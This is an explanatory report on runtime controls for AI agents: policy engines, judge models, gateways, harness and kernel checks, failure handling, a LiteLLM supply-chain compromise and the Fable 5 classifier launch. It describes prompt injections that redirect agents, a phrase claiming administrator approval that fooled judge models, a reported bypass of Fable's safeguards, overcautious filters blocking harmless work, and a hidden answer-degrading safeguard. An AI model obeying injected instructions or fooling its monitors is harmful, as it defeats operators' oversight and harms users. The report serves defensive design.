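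The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it would not stop an attack that gets the agent to write something false to its user.

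Other languages let a rule respond to events as well as calls. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule runs before a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A trigger can also be the end of the agent's task or a change in the surroundings, such as a pedestrian appearing in front of a self-driving car. The response can stop the action, run a different one, consult the user or ask a language model to reconsider.

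In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and all traffic violations in self-driving scenarios. These figures measure how well the rules stopped known hazards, but not how often they would interrupt a robot that was acting safely.

Neither kind of rule accounts well for where information came from. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, opens a confidential file and then emails someone outside the company. Each step might be permitted on its own, but together they could be data theft directed by instructions in the document. FORGE can block the email with a rule that refuses any external message that carries sensitive data and was influenced by untrusted material.

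To apply that rule, FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and links each event to those that may have influenced it. The policy engine follows the links backwards from the proposed email. If they lead to both the supplier's document and the confidential file, it blocks the call. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which a rule can refer to itself, so a label can pass along a chain of any length. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on an agent that summarises documents and emails the summaries. With only a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent none and still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

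### Separating plans from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes the agent itself. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model extracts values from untrusted material, such as incoming email, but cannot instruct the first model. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy checks these labels before each tool call.

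In the shop, the planner would write something like "read the complaint, find the order number, look up the price, refund it". The hidden text asking for 900 dollars reaches only the second model. That model could still be tricked into extracting the wrong order number, so separating the models isn't enough. A rule could require the refund amount to come from the shop's records rather than the email.

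Planning in advance suits routine work but is a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever Alice's email asks", because the planner can't see the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies another weakness in CaMeL, which writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. Some features of that language make a plan hard to analyse before it runs. The paper also describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that cannot retrain their models, because the protection is in the software around the model.

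Strict information-flow tracking can prevent a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with two sets of rules. The first, from FIDES, another system that tracks information flow, forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted material. The second, their own, checks whether the user asked for the particular action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. For comparison, they also ran a simple filter in which a model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent may use. Every configuration in their table repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, a basic defence against injection.

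| Control added | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model-chosen list of tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with its own origin rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE with the FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The FIDES rules stopped slightly more attacks than FORGE's own but left the agent able to do only a third of its tasks. The list of tools looks like a good compromise, since it removed over three-quarters of the successful attacks and reduced completed tasks by about ten percentage points. Moving from the list to FORGE's own rules reduced completed tasks by another eleven points and successful attacks by about two. A bank might accept that loss of completed tasks for the extra protection, but the kettle shop probably wouldn't.

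Rules can also help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues translated the policies in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, into FORGE rules and ran three leading models with and without them. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. An agent usually fails an airline task if it books or cancels something against policy, so blocking the action and explaining why gives the agent a chance to recover. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.5.

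### What can a gate enforce?

No gate can enforce every rule, however expressive its language. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor which watches a program run, and stops it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only "safety properties". These are rules whose breach shows at a definite point. The refund cap is a safety property because the refund that takes the total over 100 dollars breaks it, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the breach.

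Ray extends this result to agents, whose actions may be irreversible and can carry unlimited data, such as any amount or address. The theorem concerns a gate that must decide before each action and never interfere with behaviour that complies with the rule. Such a gate can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the information the gate stores is enough to determine whether the actions so far are still acceptable. For the refund cap, the gate needs to store one running total per card per day. For "send nothing after the user revokes access", it needs to store only whether the user has revoked access.

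When an agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether it will satisfy the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If the gate blocks it, it may have stopped a payment that the agent would have confirmed a minute later. The rule is also never definitely broken, because the confirmation could still arrive later.

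Ray notes that software can enforce the rule if it can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives, but such software does more than a gate that must decide at once. A deployer could also choose a different rule, such as "Make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed." This is a safety property, and it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. With a 24-hour deadline, a monitor could detect a breach and raise an alert, but blocking actions still can't force anyone to send a confirmation.

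Software can also check such rules against CaMeL's plans, which are written before the agent acts. For example, it can check whether each payment step has a confirmation step after it. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, to verify plans in advance. A plan that includes a confirmation step could still fail halfway if the confirmation service is down.

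More expressive languages also make mistakes harder to find. A set of rules that can never block anything probably contains an error, but Ray proves that no program can detect this in every case if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can always detect it in a restricted language that covers spending caps, quotas and revoked access. Most organizations should use a language of that kind.

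### Why does a rule about personal data need a judge?

Only part of the rule "Never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list" is simple to enforce. Software can compare the recipient with a list, but someone or something also has to decide whether the message contains personal data. Pattern matching can't reliably detect that "the woman at number 12 who just had surgery" identifies a person. Ray's theorem takes the answers to such questions as given. If a model supplies them, the gate will enforce the rule perfectly, but the answers will sometimes be wrong, so the trade-off between misses and false blocks returns.

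An attacker can also target the judge. Ray tested 11 model judges by adding to their input a 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges, and the results for the other three were too uncertain to show a change. This attack doesn't work on the refund cap, because the wording of an email can't change whether 105 is more than 100.

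A deployer can sometimes replace the judge with a rule about origin. FORGE can check whether anything from the customer database might have influenced an email, instead of whether the email contains personal data. This doesn't require the software to understand the message, but it blocks much more. FORGE treats whatever a model writes as something that may depend on everything in the history it received. Once the agent has looked up a customer, all its later messages in that conversation count as influenced by the database, including one that only gives the shop's opening hours. Someone also has to label the sensitive sources correctly.

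### Fast rules and slow judges

Checking explicit rules adds very little delay. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of 0.72 milliseconds for a FORGE decision with 32 agents running at once, including the request's round trip to the monitor. The researchers He and Yu report a median of 12.4 milliseconds for their own prototype, which controls cloud computing equipment. They cite 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, another system that checks actions in advance. These figures come from different tests, but a user would hardly notice any of these delays.

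Model-based judges are far slower. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed call, and decide whether the call is safe. The model took 599.9 milliseconds per call, roughly 800 times as long as FORGE. Two comparable guard models took about 900 milliseconds. With an average of 4.22 calls per task, StepGuard added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

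That percentage is small partly because the tasks were slow, at about 35 seconds each. In the AgentDojo tests by Palumbo and colleagues, which used a different agent, a run without FORGE took 5.93 seconds on average, so adding 2.53 seconds would have made it over 40% longer.

Refusing an agent's call adds delay beyond the time spent on the decision, because the agent then has to choose another action, which usually means more calls to a slow model. FORGE's own rules raised the average AgentDojo run time from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, even though its checks take under a millisecond. A deployer who wants a faster agent may therefore gain more from rules that refuse fewer legitimate calls than from a faster policy engine.

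Judges can justify the delay they add because they handle cases that no written rule covers. On AgentDojo, StepGuard cut successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, while the agent's completion of ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 89.7% to 90.7%. FORGE stopped a similar share of attacks on the same benchmark, but the agent failed many more tasks, though the two papers used different agents. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, StepGuard cut successful attacks from 21.2% to 9.3%. In a third test, on requests that are themselves harmful, it substantially reduced harmful behaviour but also lowered the completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues did not test StepGuard against attackers who adapt to it, and they acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee.

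A less specialised judge can be much more disruptive. Ray used a 3-billion-parameter model as a gate for another agent. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the gate blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 pairs of runs, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on, because blocking one action changed what the agent did next.

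A system should let rules decide whatever they can and call a judge only for the rest. For example, if an email's recipient is on the approved list, the email already satisfies the personal-data rule, so the judge doesn't need to spend 600 milliseconds reading it. FORGE supports this by letting a rule call a classifier as one of its conditions.

### Who writes the rules?

The people who know what an agent should be allowed to do often cannot write a policy. A shop manager knows when to make an exception for a broken coffee machine, but an engineer has to turn that knowledge into conditions on a tool call. The rules then need maintenance. If a software update changes the refund tool so that it takes cents instead of dollars, a limit of 100 will block every refund over a dollar. A change from cents to dollars would permit refunds a hundred times too large.

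Writing rules by hand is slow and error-prone, so several research groups have used language models to draft them. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. For household robots, 95.56% of the actions that the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. A deployer who watched only the alerts could easily overlook the hazards the rules missed. In driving tests, the o1-written rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, whereas the paper's main set of rules prevented them in all eight.

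In Progent, a model reads the user's task, drafts a policy listing the permitted calls, and revises it as the agent learns more. Nobody has to write a policy for every possible request, but the model may read an attacker's instructions while revising the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that these instructions could lead the model to loosen the rules. The current version of Progent passes each revision to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions allows anything that another does not. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while those that add permissions need approval.

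On AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval, so a person could reasonably review them. The reviewer must still distinguish a permission the task requires from one an attacker wants, and both can arise from the same email. A deployer can set Progent to approve every expansion of permissions automatically, but that would remove much of the protection.

Other systems translate a written policy into rules before the agent starts work. Palumbo and colleagues describe checking that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the original text. Nothing guarantees that the translation is correct, and the monitor will enforce any mistakes in it.

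*Think Before You Act* (2026) shows how translating a policy into checks can go wrong. Its system, JevAct, uses a model to turn a company's policy into code and yes-or-no questions for a judge. In one case, a phone company's policy required switching on roaming for customers who were travelling. The model's first version treated this step as settled if the customer was "not travelling", even when nobody had asked. The developers had to instruct the model not to treat a condition as ruled out just because nobody had discussed it.

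JevAct's developers also removed questions that the judge flagged too often. They dropped 17 of 86 questions for the airline benchmark and five of 75 for a telecoms one. This reduces false alarms, but some of the dropped questions may have represented real requirements. On telecoms tasks, all eight models tested became more reliable, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On the same measure, four models improved on airline tasks and two got worse. JevAct also cannot guarantee that an agent follows the rules, because once the agent has used up its two revisions of a proposed change, the next version goes through without a check.

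Kachuee and colleagues had a coding agent write MAS-Guard's descriptions of what each agent may do and which agents may communicate. The coding agent worked from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases that were separate from the test cases. Across six benchmarks, the complete system reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model being protected. But MAS-Guard also includes model-based judges, so the reduction can't be attributed to the written policies alone. A real company's policies are also likely to be less tidy than a benchmark's documentation, with exceptions that nobody has written down.

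## Where in the software stack should the controls sit?

A control's position determines which actions it can check, what information it has, who maintains it and how much delay it adds. The kettle shop could put a control in any of five places: the model provider's service, a gateway, the harness, the shop's own application, or the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

### Inside the model provider's service

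Companies that host models can filter each prompt before the model processes it and each reply afterwards. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a filter, Bedrock Guardrails, for models on its Bedrock service. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that the filter does not cover what an agent does next. If the model behind a shop's agent replies with a request for a 900-dollar refund, the shop's own software runs the refund tool, and the provider does not check the arguments first.

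AWS runs the filter, and the customer chooses its settings. Since April 2026, a central security team has been able to require one guardrail for every Bedrock call across a company's accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Individual teams can add their own guardrails, and Bedrock applies all of them. Administrators must create the required guardrail separately in each region, and AWS charges for each guardrail applied to a call (AWS, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, 2026). The filter adds its own processing time but probably little network delay, because the text is going to the provider anyway.

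Microsoft's equivalent is part of Foundry, its service for hosting models and agents. The filter is on by default for nearly all models, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn it off for many of them. Microsoft trained and tested the main text classifiers in eight languages. Polish isn't one of them, so a shop whose customers write in Polish should run its own tests.

Foundry can also check tool calls and their results, which brings a provider's filter closer to the agent's actions. Microsoft offers these checks as a preview, and only for agents built in its own Agent Service. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If a team gives its agent a guardrail without violence checks, the agent loses any violence checks set on the model.

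### In a gateway

A gateway can inspect the full content of each request it carries between the harness and its models or tools, including the tool's name and arguments. A company's platform or security team typically runs the gateway and can change a rule for many agents at once without changing the agents' code.

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit can do this job for tools. Microsoft says it scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the agent reads them, applies rules to each call and inspects each response. Checking responses helps the shop because an order lookup could return text that a fraudster typed into the address field.

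Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* puts policy evaluation at less than 0.1 milliseconds and a network round trip at 1 to 10 milliseconds when parts of the system run on different machines. Microsoft estimates a total of 5 to 50 milliseconds for messages between agents, which also need identity checks. These are the developer's own figures, and they exclude the time taken by any model-based judge.

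The larger drawback is that someone has to keep the gateway running and connect every new tool to it. If a developer connects a tool directly because it's quicker, the gateway never receives the calls.

### In the harness

The harness has more context than a gateway, because it runs the conversation and dispatches each tool call. A check there can use the tool's name, its arguments and the earlier turns of the session. Coding agents such as Claude Code have permission modes in the harness that determine whether an action can proceed or needs the user's approval.

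Developers can also add their own checks. Strands, AWS's toolkit for building agents, provides hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where a developer's code can run. AWS recommends running checks before the request reaches the model, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns its result. Its sample code sends text to the same Bedrock filter at each point, so each check adds a network call. To limit the delay, AWS suggests using fast checks, such as patterns and lists of allowed values, alongside model-based ones.

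The sample code also shows why a content filter is not enough at this position. Before a tool runs, the code sends only text arguments to the filter, so a refund amount stored as a number is not checked. A filter for harmful content would be unlikely to flag the number 900 anyway. The shop needs an ordinary rule at that hook, such as its daily refund cap.

The agent's developers usually maintain these checks. Hooks differ between frameworks, so a company whose agents use three frameworks may have to write and test the same cap three times.

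### In the application process

A developer can instead build a policy engine or filter into the application as a library. The shop's application already has the order record and the customer's account in memory, so a check there can use them without a network request. In small systems the application and the harness may be the same program, but the distinction matters when a company buys its harness and writes the rest.

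Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a library that lets developers use a dedicated language to define checks on a model's inputs, outputs and actions. Microsoft's toolkit also works as a library, and a developer can load a folder of policies with three lines of code. Microsoft reports a total overhead of less than 0.1 milliseconds when one agent runs in one process.

Arcjet, a commercial product, uses a similar arrangement. It returns a decision before the action runs, and the application then stops the action, asks a person or gives the agent an explanation, according to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*. Security staff can change the policy without redeploying the application, but developers still have to put the check in the right places and write the code that acts on its decision.

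A control library can run in the same process as the agent it is meant to restrain. An attacker who takes over that process might be able to interfere with the library's checks, which would violate Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. Microsoft describes its toolkit as application software that does not isolate the agent, and recommends containers and network restrictions underneath it.

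### In the operating system

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs normally have to go through it to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A control in the kernel can therefore examine these operations even if the agent never makes a formal tool call.

The disadvantage is that the kernel has little information about what an action means. It may record that a program connected to the payment service, but not that the program asked for a 900-dollar refund on a 40-dollar kettle. It also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

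ActPlane, a research system, enforces rules in the kernel with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run there. Infrastructure staff would normally manage a control like this, and it has to run on the same machine as the agent. Toyoda and colleagues did not measure how much delay ActPlane adds, but they found that it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. A company that updates its servers every month would have good reason to worry about the upkeep.

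### How many action paths does each position check?

The main evidence on this question comes from guardscope. Toyoda and colleagues took eight designs, one of which had no control, and worked out which of 15 action paths each design would check.

| Design | Paths checked, out of 15 | Information available to the control |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | None |
| Gateway for network tools | 1 | Full content of the requests it carries |
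| Same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | Same as above |
| Same restriction, with all tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | Same as above |
| Harness permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | Both of these kinds |
| Policy engine in the process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and process history |

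The table leaves out paths where the answer depends on the setup. Most of the products and research systems the researchers classified use the designs with narrower coverage. ActPlane was the only kernel-level system they found that they could use to test enforcement.

To test these predictions, the researchers built all eight designs and ran the same 15 actions on each. They used real controls, including Microsoft's toolkit as a gateway and ActPlane in the kernel. When a control reported blocking an action, they checked the kernel's records for evidence that it had happened anyway.

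Before they started measuring, they also confirmed that each control refused an action its policy prohibited and recorded the refusal. This check is sensible for any deployer, because a control can start successfully without enforcing anything.

The results matched the predictions for the kinds of action tested. A plain gateway produced the same counts with a second, independently developed harness, which suggests that the result did not depend on one harness's design.

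ActPlane covered much less than a control in the kernel could. It checked seven of the 15 actions, blocked one of those seven, and missed all the tool calls. A kernel control only checks the types of event its developers have connected it to, so 13 paths is the most such a control could cover, not the coverage of any existing product.

The test actions used only four paths, so the results for the other 11 rest on the researchers' analysis of the designs. There is no proof that their list of paths is complete. The tests used software to replay a fixed set of actions instead of running a language model. This made the designs easier to compare but did not measure how often a real agent would use each path. For example, an agent that only issues refunds through a network tool might do all its work on the one path that a plain gateway checks.

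A checked action may also get the wrong verdict. If the shop's cap is set to 1,000 dollars instead of 100, the fraudulent 900-dollar refund passes, and guardscope still counts it as checked.

### Does adding another layer help?

Adding a gateway to harness permissions does not increase the number of checked paths, which stays at five. When Toyoda and colleagues tested the two together, both controls checked the same seven tool calls, and the other eight actions took effect without any policy check.

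It can still improve the decisions on those seven. The harness has the conversation, so it can check whether the customer asked for a refund, while the gateway has the request that the payment tool will receive. If the amount differs between the two, something has gone wrong. Each check can also catch the other's mistakes, unless both rely on the same incorrect data.

Five of the 15 paths bypass every design except the kernel one, so no combination of gateways, harness permissions and in-process policy engines will cover them.

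Combining the harness with the kernel is more promising because they miss different actions. In the separate tests, harness permissions checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the eight remaining actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15. The researchers recommend such a combination but did not test the two together. The kernel controls would also still have to decide based on file names and network addresses.

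Adding layers also creates more places where rules can conflict. Microsoft describes agent security as scattered across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines, with no single description of how they should work together. It proposes the Agent Control Specification, which uses one portable file to define where and when each policy applies. This could help the shop notice that it raised its refund cap in the gateway but not in the harness. Even with such a file, actions that bypass a control would not be subject to it.

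### Limiting what the agent can reach

Deployers can also reduce the number of actions that need checking by limiting what an agent can access. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent on someone's laptop typically inherits that person's access. This often includes the whole network, the file system and credentials held in memory. A customer-service agent needs almost none of this access.

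Network isolation limits the addresses that an agent's machine can contact. Suppose the shop allows only its mail server, order database and payment service. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to upload the customer list to an unknown website, the connection fails even if every filter missed the instruction. In the guardscope tests, kernel records confirmed that blocking direct network access stopped both actions that relied on it, without any classifier having to recognise them as harmful.

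A sandbox limits what a program can use on the machine, such as files and other programs. It is especially useful for agents that write and run code, because nobody can list every command they might try. The software that runs the model also needs isolation, in case an attacker exploits a flaw in that software or someone loads a malicious model. Red Hat recommends using at least a container.

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do at the services it is allowed to reach. Red Hat recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived tokens that grant only the access each task requires. The shop could give its agent a database account that can read only the verified customer's orders. If the payment service supports spending limits, the shop could also set one there, and the limit would apply even to a request that bypassed the harness and the gateway.

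Short token lifetimes matter because an agent can carry a token from one task into the next. In Microsoft's example, an agent receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, which doesn't involve email. An attacker who gains control of the agent during the second task can also send email. Microsoft's toolkit does not track or revoke such tokens, so the deployer needs a separate system to make them expire.

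These restrictions are coarse, so an agent with permission to email customers can still send one customer another's address. They also need maintenance, since an agent may stop working when a supplier changes its web address. Still, most deployers should set them up before buying a better filter, because they protect against mistakes that the filter would miss.

### What should happen when a control breaks?

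A control's position affects how it fails. If all tool calls must pass through a gateway, they stop when the gateway stops. A hook in the harness that calls an external filter needs code to handle the filter failing to respond. AWS's sample hook has no such code, so a developer who copies it should test what happens when the filter is unavailable.

The same product can fail closed in one situation and open in another. Microsoft's toolkit blocks an action if it hits an error while evaluating a policy. But if no policies are loaded, it allows every action by default, and the dashboard may still label the agent "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, in which every permitted action needs an explicit rule.

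Failing closed can also turn a small configuration mistake into an outage. Bedrock returns an error if a company enforces a guardrail on a type of model that doesn't support it. AWS also warns customers not to include an automated reasoning policy in an enforced guardrail, because it causes runtime failures. An administrator who makes that mistake for the whole company could stop every team's model calls.

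Whether a chat assistant should keep running when a filter fails depends on what the filter prevents. An assistant that only answers questions about a shop's products can run without its politeness filter, because the model's training would still prevent many rude replies. A general-purpose assistant that can discuss dangerous chemistry should fail closed on such topics or switch to a less capable model, because one unfiltered conversation could do serious harm.

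A payment agent should normally fail closed. Suppose the refund check goes down for an hour, and the shop receives 49 honest requests and one fraudulent request for 900 dollars. Holding all 50 makes 49 customers wait an hour, while letting them through could cost 900 dollars. Fraud may also be more common than usual during an outage, because an attacker who can break the check by flooding it with requests can send fraudulent ones while it is down.

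A system can fail closed without rejecting every request. The shop can hold refunds in a queue and process them once the check recovers, or have staff approve urgent ones. If only a slow model-based judge has failed, the fixed rules can keep running, and the shop might still pay small refunds that meet all of them. If an agent orders medicine for a hospital, a long queue could be dangerous, so the hospital would need someone who can take over at any hour.

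### The gateway as a shared risk

A gateway makes central control easier, but it also makes many agents depend on one service. If it fails closed, the shop's harmless product assistant stops along with its refund agent. Running several copies of the gateway protects against a broken server, but not against a faulty rule or software update that reaches all of them. During an outage, staff may be tempted to connect the agents directly to their tools, which restores the service but removes the checks.

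A gateway that sends requests to several model providers also needs credentials for each of them. Storing these credentials in the gateway lets the company keep them out of its individual agents, but anyone who compromises the gateway may get them all.

LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, was seriously compromised in October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used it to enter an internal tool and steal an access token. The token carried the full permissions of the owner of the company's code repositories, so the attacker gained control over all of them. On October 21, the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM through the project's official release system.

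That version was available on the main public Python package index for less than two hours, and as a container image for about two and a half. It contained code designed to steal cloud logins, developer secrets and keys for AI services, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The code could run even if the application on an affected machine never used LiteLLM.

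Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the LiteLLM release. The number of affected organisations is probably much smaller, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

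It was LiteLLM's second compromise that year. Help Net Security reports that after the first, in March, security researchers linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains. The March attackers had also targeted security scanners. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes Kiran Raj, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, who explains that these tools run in places likely to contain valuable credentials.

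In both cases, the attackers turned LiteLLM's gateway software itself into a way to steal secrets. They did not need to defeat its checks on prompts or tool calls, so a more accurate filter inside the gateway would not have helped.

Deployers can limit this risk by choosing an exact version of the software and testing updates before installing them. In October, older versions of LiteLLM were safe, but container images labelled "latest" delivered the malicious one. A company could also run separate gateways for its payment agents and its chatbots, each with different credentials and spending limits. After a compromise, the company has to replace every credential the affected machines could reach, because stolen keys still work after it installs a clean version.

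## What has happened when products relied on these controls or lacked them?

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a good test of runtime controls, because the company considered the underlying model too dangerous to sell to the public without them. Three days later, a reported weakness in the controls led to the whole product becoming unavailable for nearly three weeks.

### One model, two products

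On June 9, Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use with a new set of classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners who defend software and infrastructure. In April, Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of this class to similar partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release at that time.

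Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic argued that this fallback was a far better experience than a refusal. It also said that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in sessions without a fallback.

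Anthropic also began keeping all Fable traffic, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests, like the thirty kettle refunds. The company later acknowledged that this policy had "real costs for us with customers".

### The safety margin

Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to let a request through only if it looked very clearly safe, expecting that they would also block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and says that Fable's was much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic accepted many more false blocks in order to miss fewer harmful requests.

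The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. If someone gets slightly past the filter's boundary, the first material they reach is probably harmless. A jailbreak has to go further to reach dangerous help, and further still to unlock a whole class of it.

The launch filter blocked almost everything about biology and chemistry. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

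According to Anthropic, the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified interventions, so it is not a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's earlier weapons filter flagged, because a session can contain many requests. If each session has 20 requests and each request has an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions will include at least one flag.

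An average also doesn't show which users get the most fallbacks. An accountant might use Fable for months without one, while a biologist might get one in almost every session.

Users soon reported that harmless requests triggered the filters. Understanding AI's newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though it later got a normal answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. These accounts don't show how often harmless requests triggered the filters.

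In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the launch by arguing that the practical alternative was Opus for every request. In thezvi's view, customers who got Opus 5% of the time were still better off than before, and those who disliked the restrictions could keep using Opus.

This argument is good for someone who uses Fable to answer occasional questions, but weaker for a company that builds a long process on the model, because one switch partway through can spoil hours of work. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The article gives no usage figures.

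### What happens during a fallback?

When a request triggers the filter in Anthropic's own apps, the app displays a notice, automatically reruns the request on an Opus model and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. After the switch, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the filter again, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

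Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. This makes sense because dangerous material can arrive in a file as easily as in a message. But someone who asks for a summary of a folder could trigger a fallback because of a document they have never opened, and would find the result hard to understand or correct.

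Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get no automatic fallback unless they configure one. Without it, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally indicates success, along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake the blocked request for a finished one. If an agent reviews hundreds of files overnight, its operators might not notice the blocked request until morning.

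Fallbacks also make billing more complicated. If the filter stops a reply partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced, then pays separately for the Opus answer. If the filter acts before any output, Anthropic charges for blocks in biology, distillation and AI development, but not in other categories. Anthropic says it charges for these to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that these categories have the lowest false positive rates. A customer whose harmless request triggers one of these filters can still pay without getting an answer.

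Anthropic left the production safeguards on when it tested the performance of Fable 5.1, Fable's successor, so the results reflect some of this drawback. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, any task in which the safeguards intervened scored zero. In most other tests, an Opus model completed the affected tasks. This approach is useful to buyers because they are buying the model and its safeguards together.

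### The safeguard users couldn't see

Anthropic had planned a fourth restriction that gave users no notice. When Fable detected requests related to building cutting-edge AI models, it would still answer, but software would make the answer less useful. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected to the hidden restriction within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected criticism from open-source developers, a former White House adviser and former Anthropic staff. Many accepted that a company may refuse some work but thought it should say when it does. Anthropic apologised the next day and replaced the restriction with a visible fallback.

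Anthropic gave a technical reason for initially hiding the safeguard. According to its notice, reproduced by Willison (2026), a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Anthropic warned that making this safeguard visible would therefore mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

thezvi accepts that reasoning but thinks the hidden safeguard was a mistake, because many more people would worry about secret interference than would ever experience it. If 0.03% of requests get a weakened answer, users may suspect the same of any disappointing answer about machine learning.

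Hidden interventions also prevent a company from telling whether a poor answer came from its own prompt, the model or the provider's filter, and they leave outside researchers unsure whether their tests measure the model's real ability. For most products, these problems would outweigh the benefit of a somewhat lower false positive rate.

### The suspension and return

Amazon researchers reported a way to get past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States.

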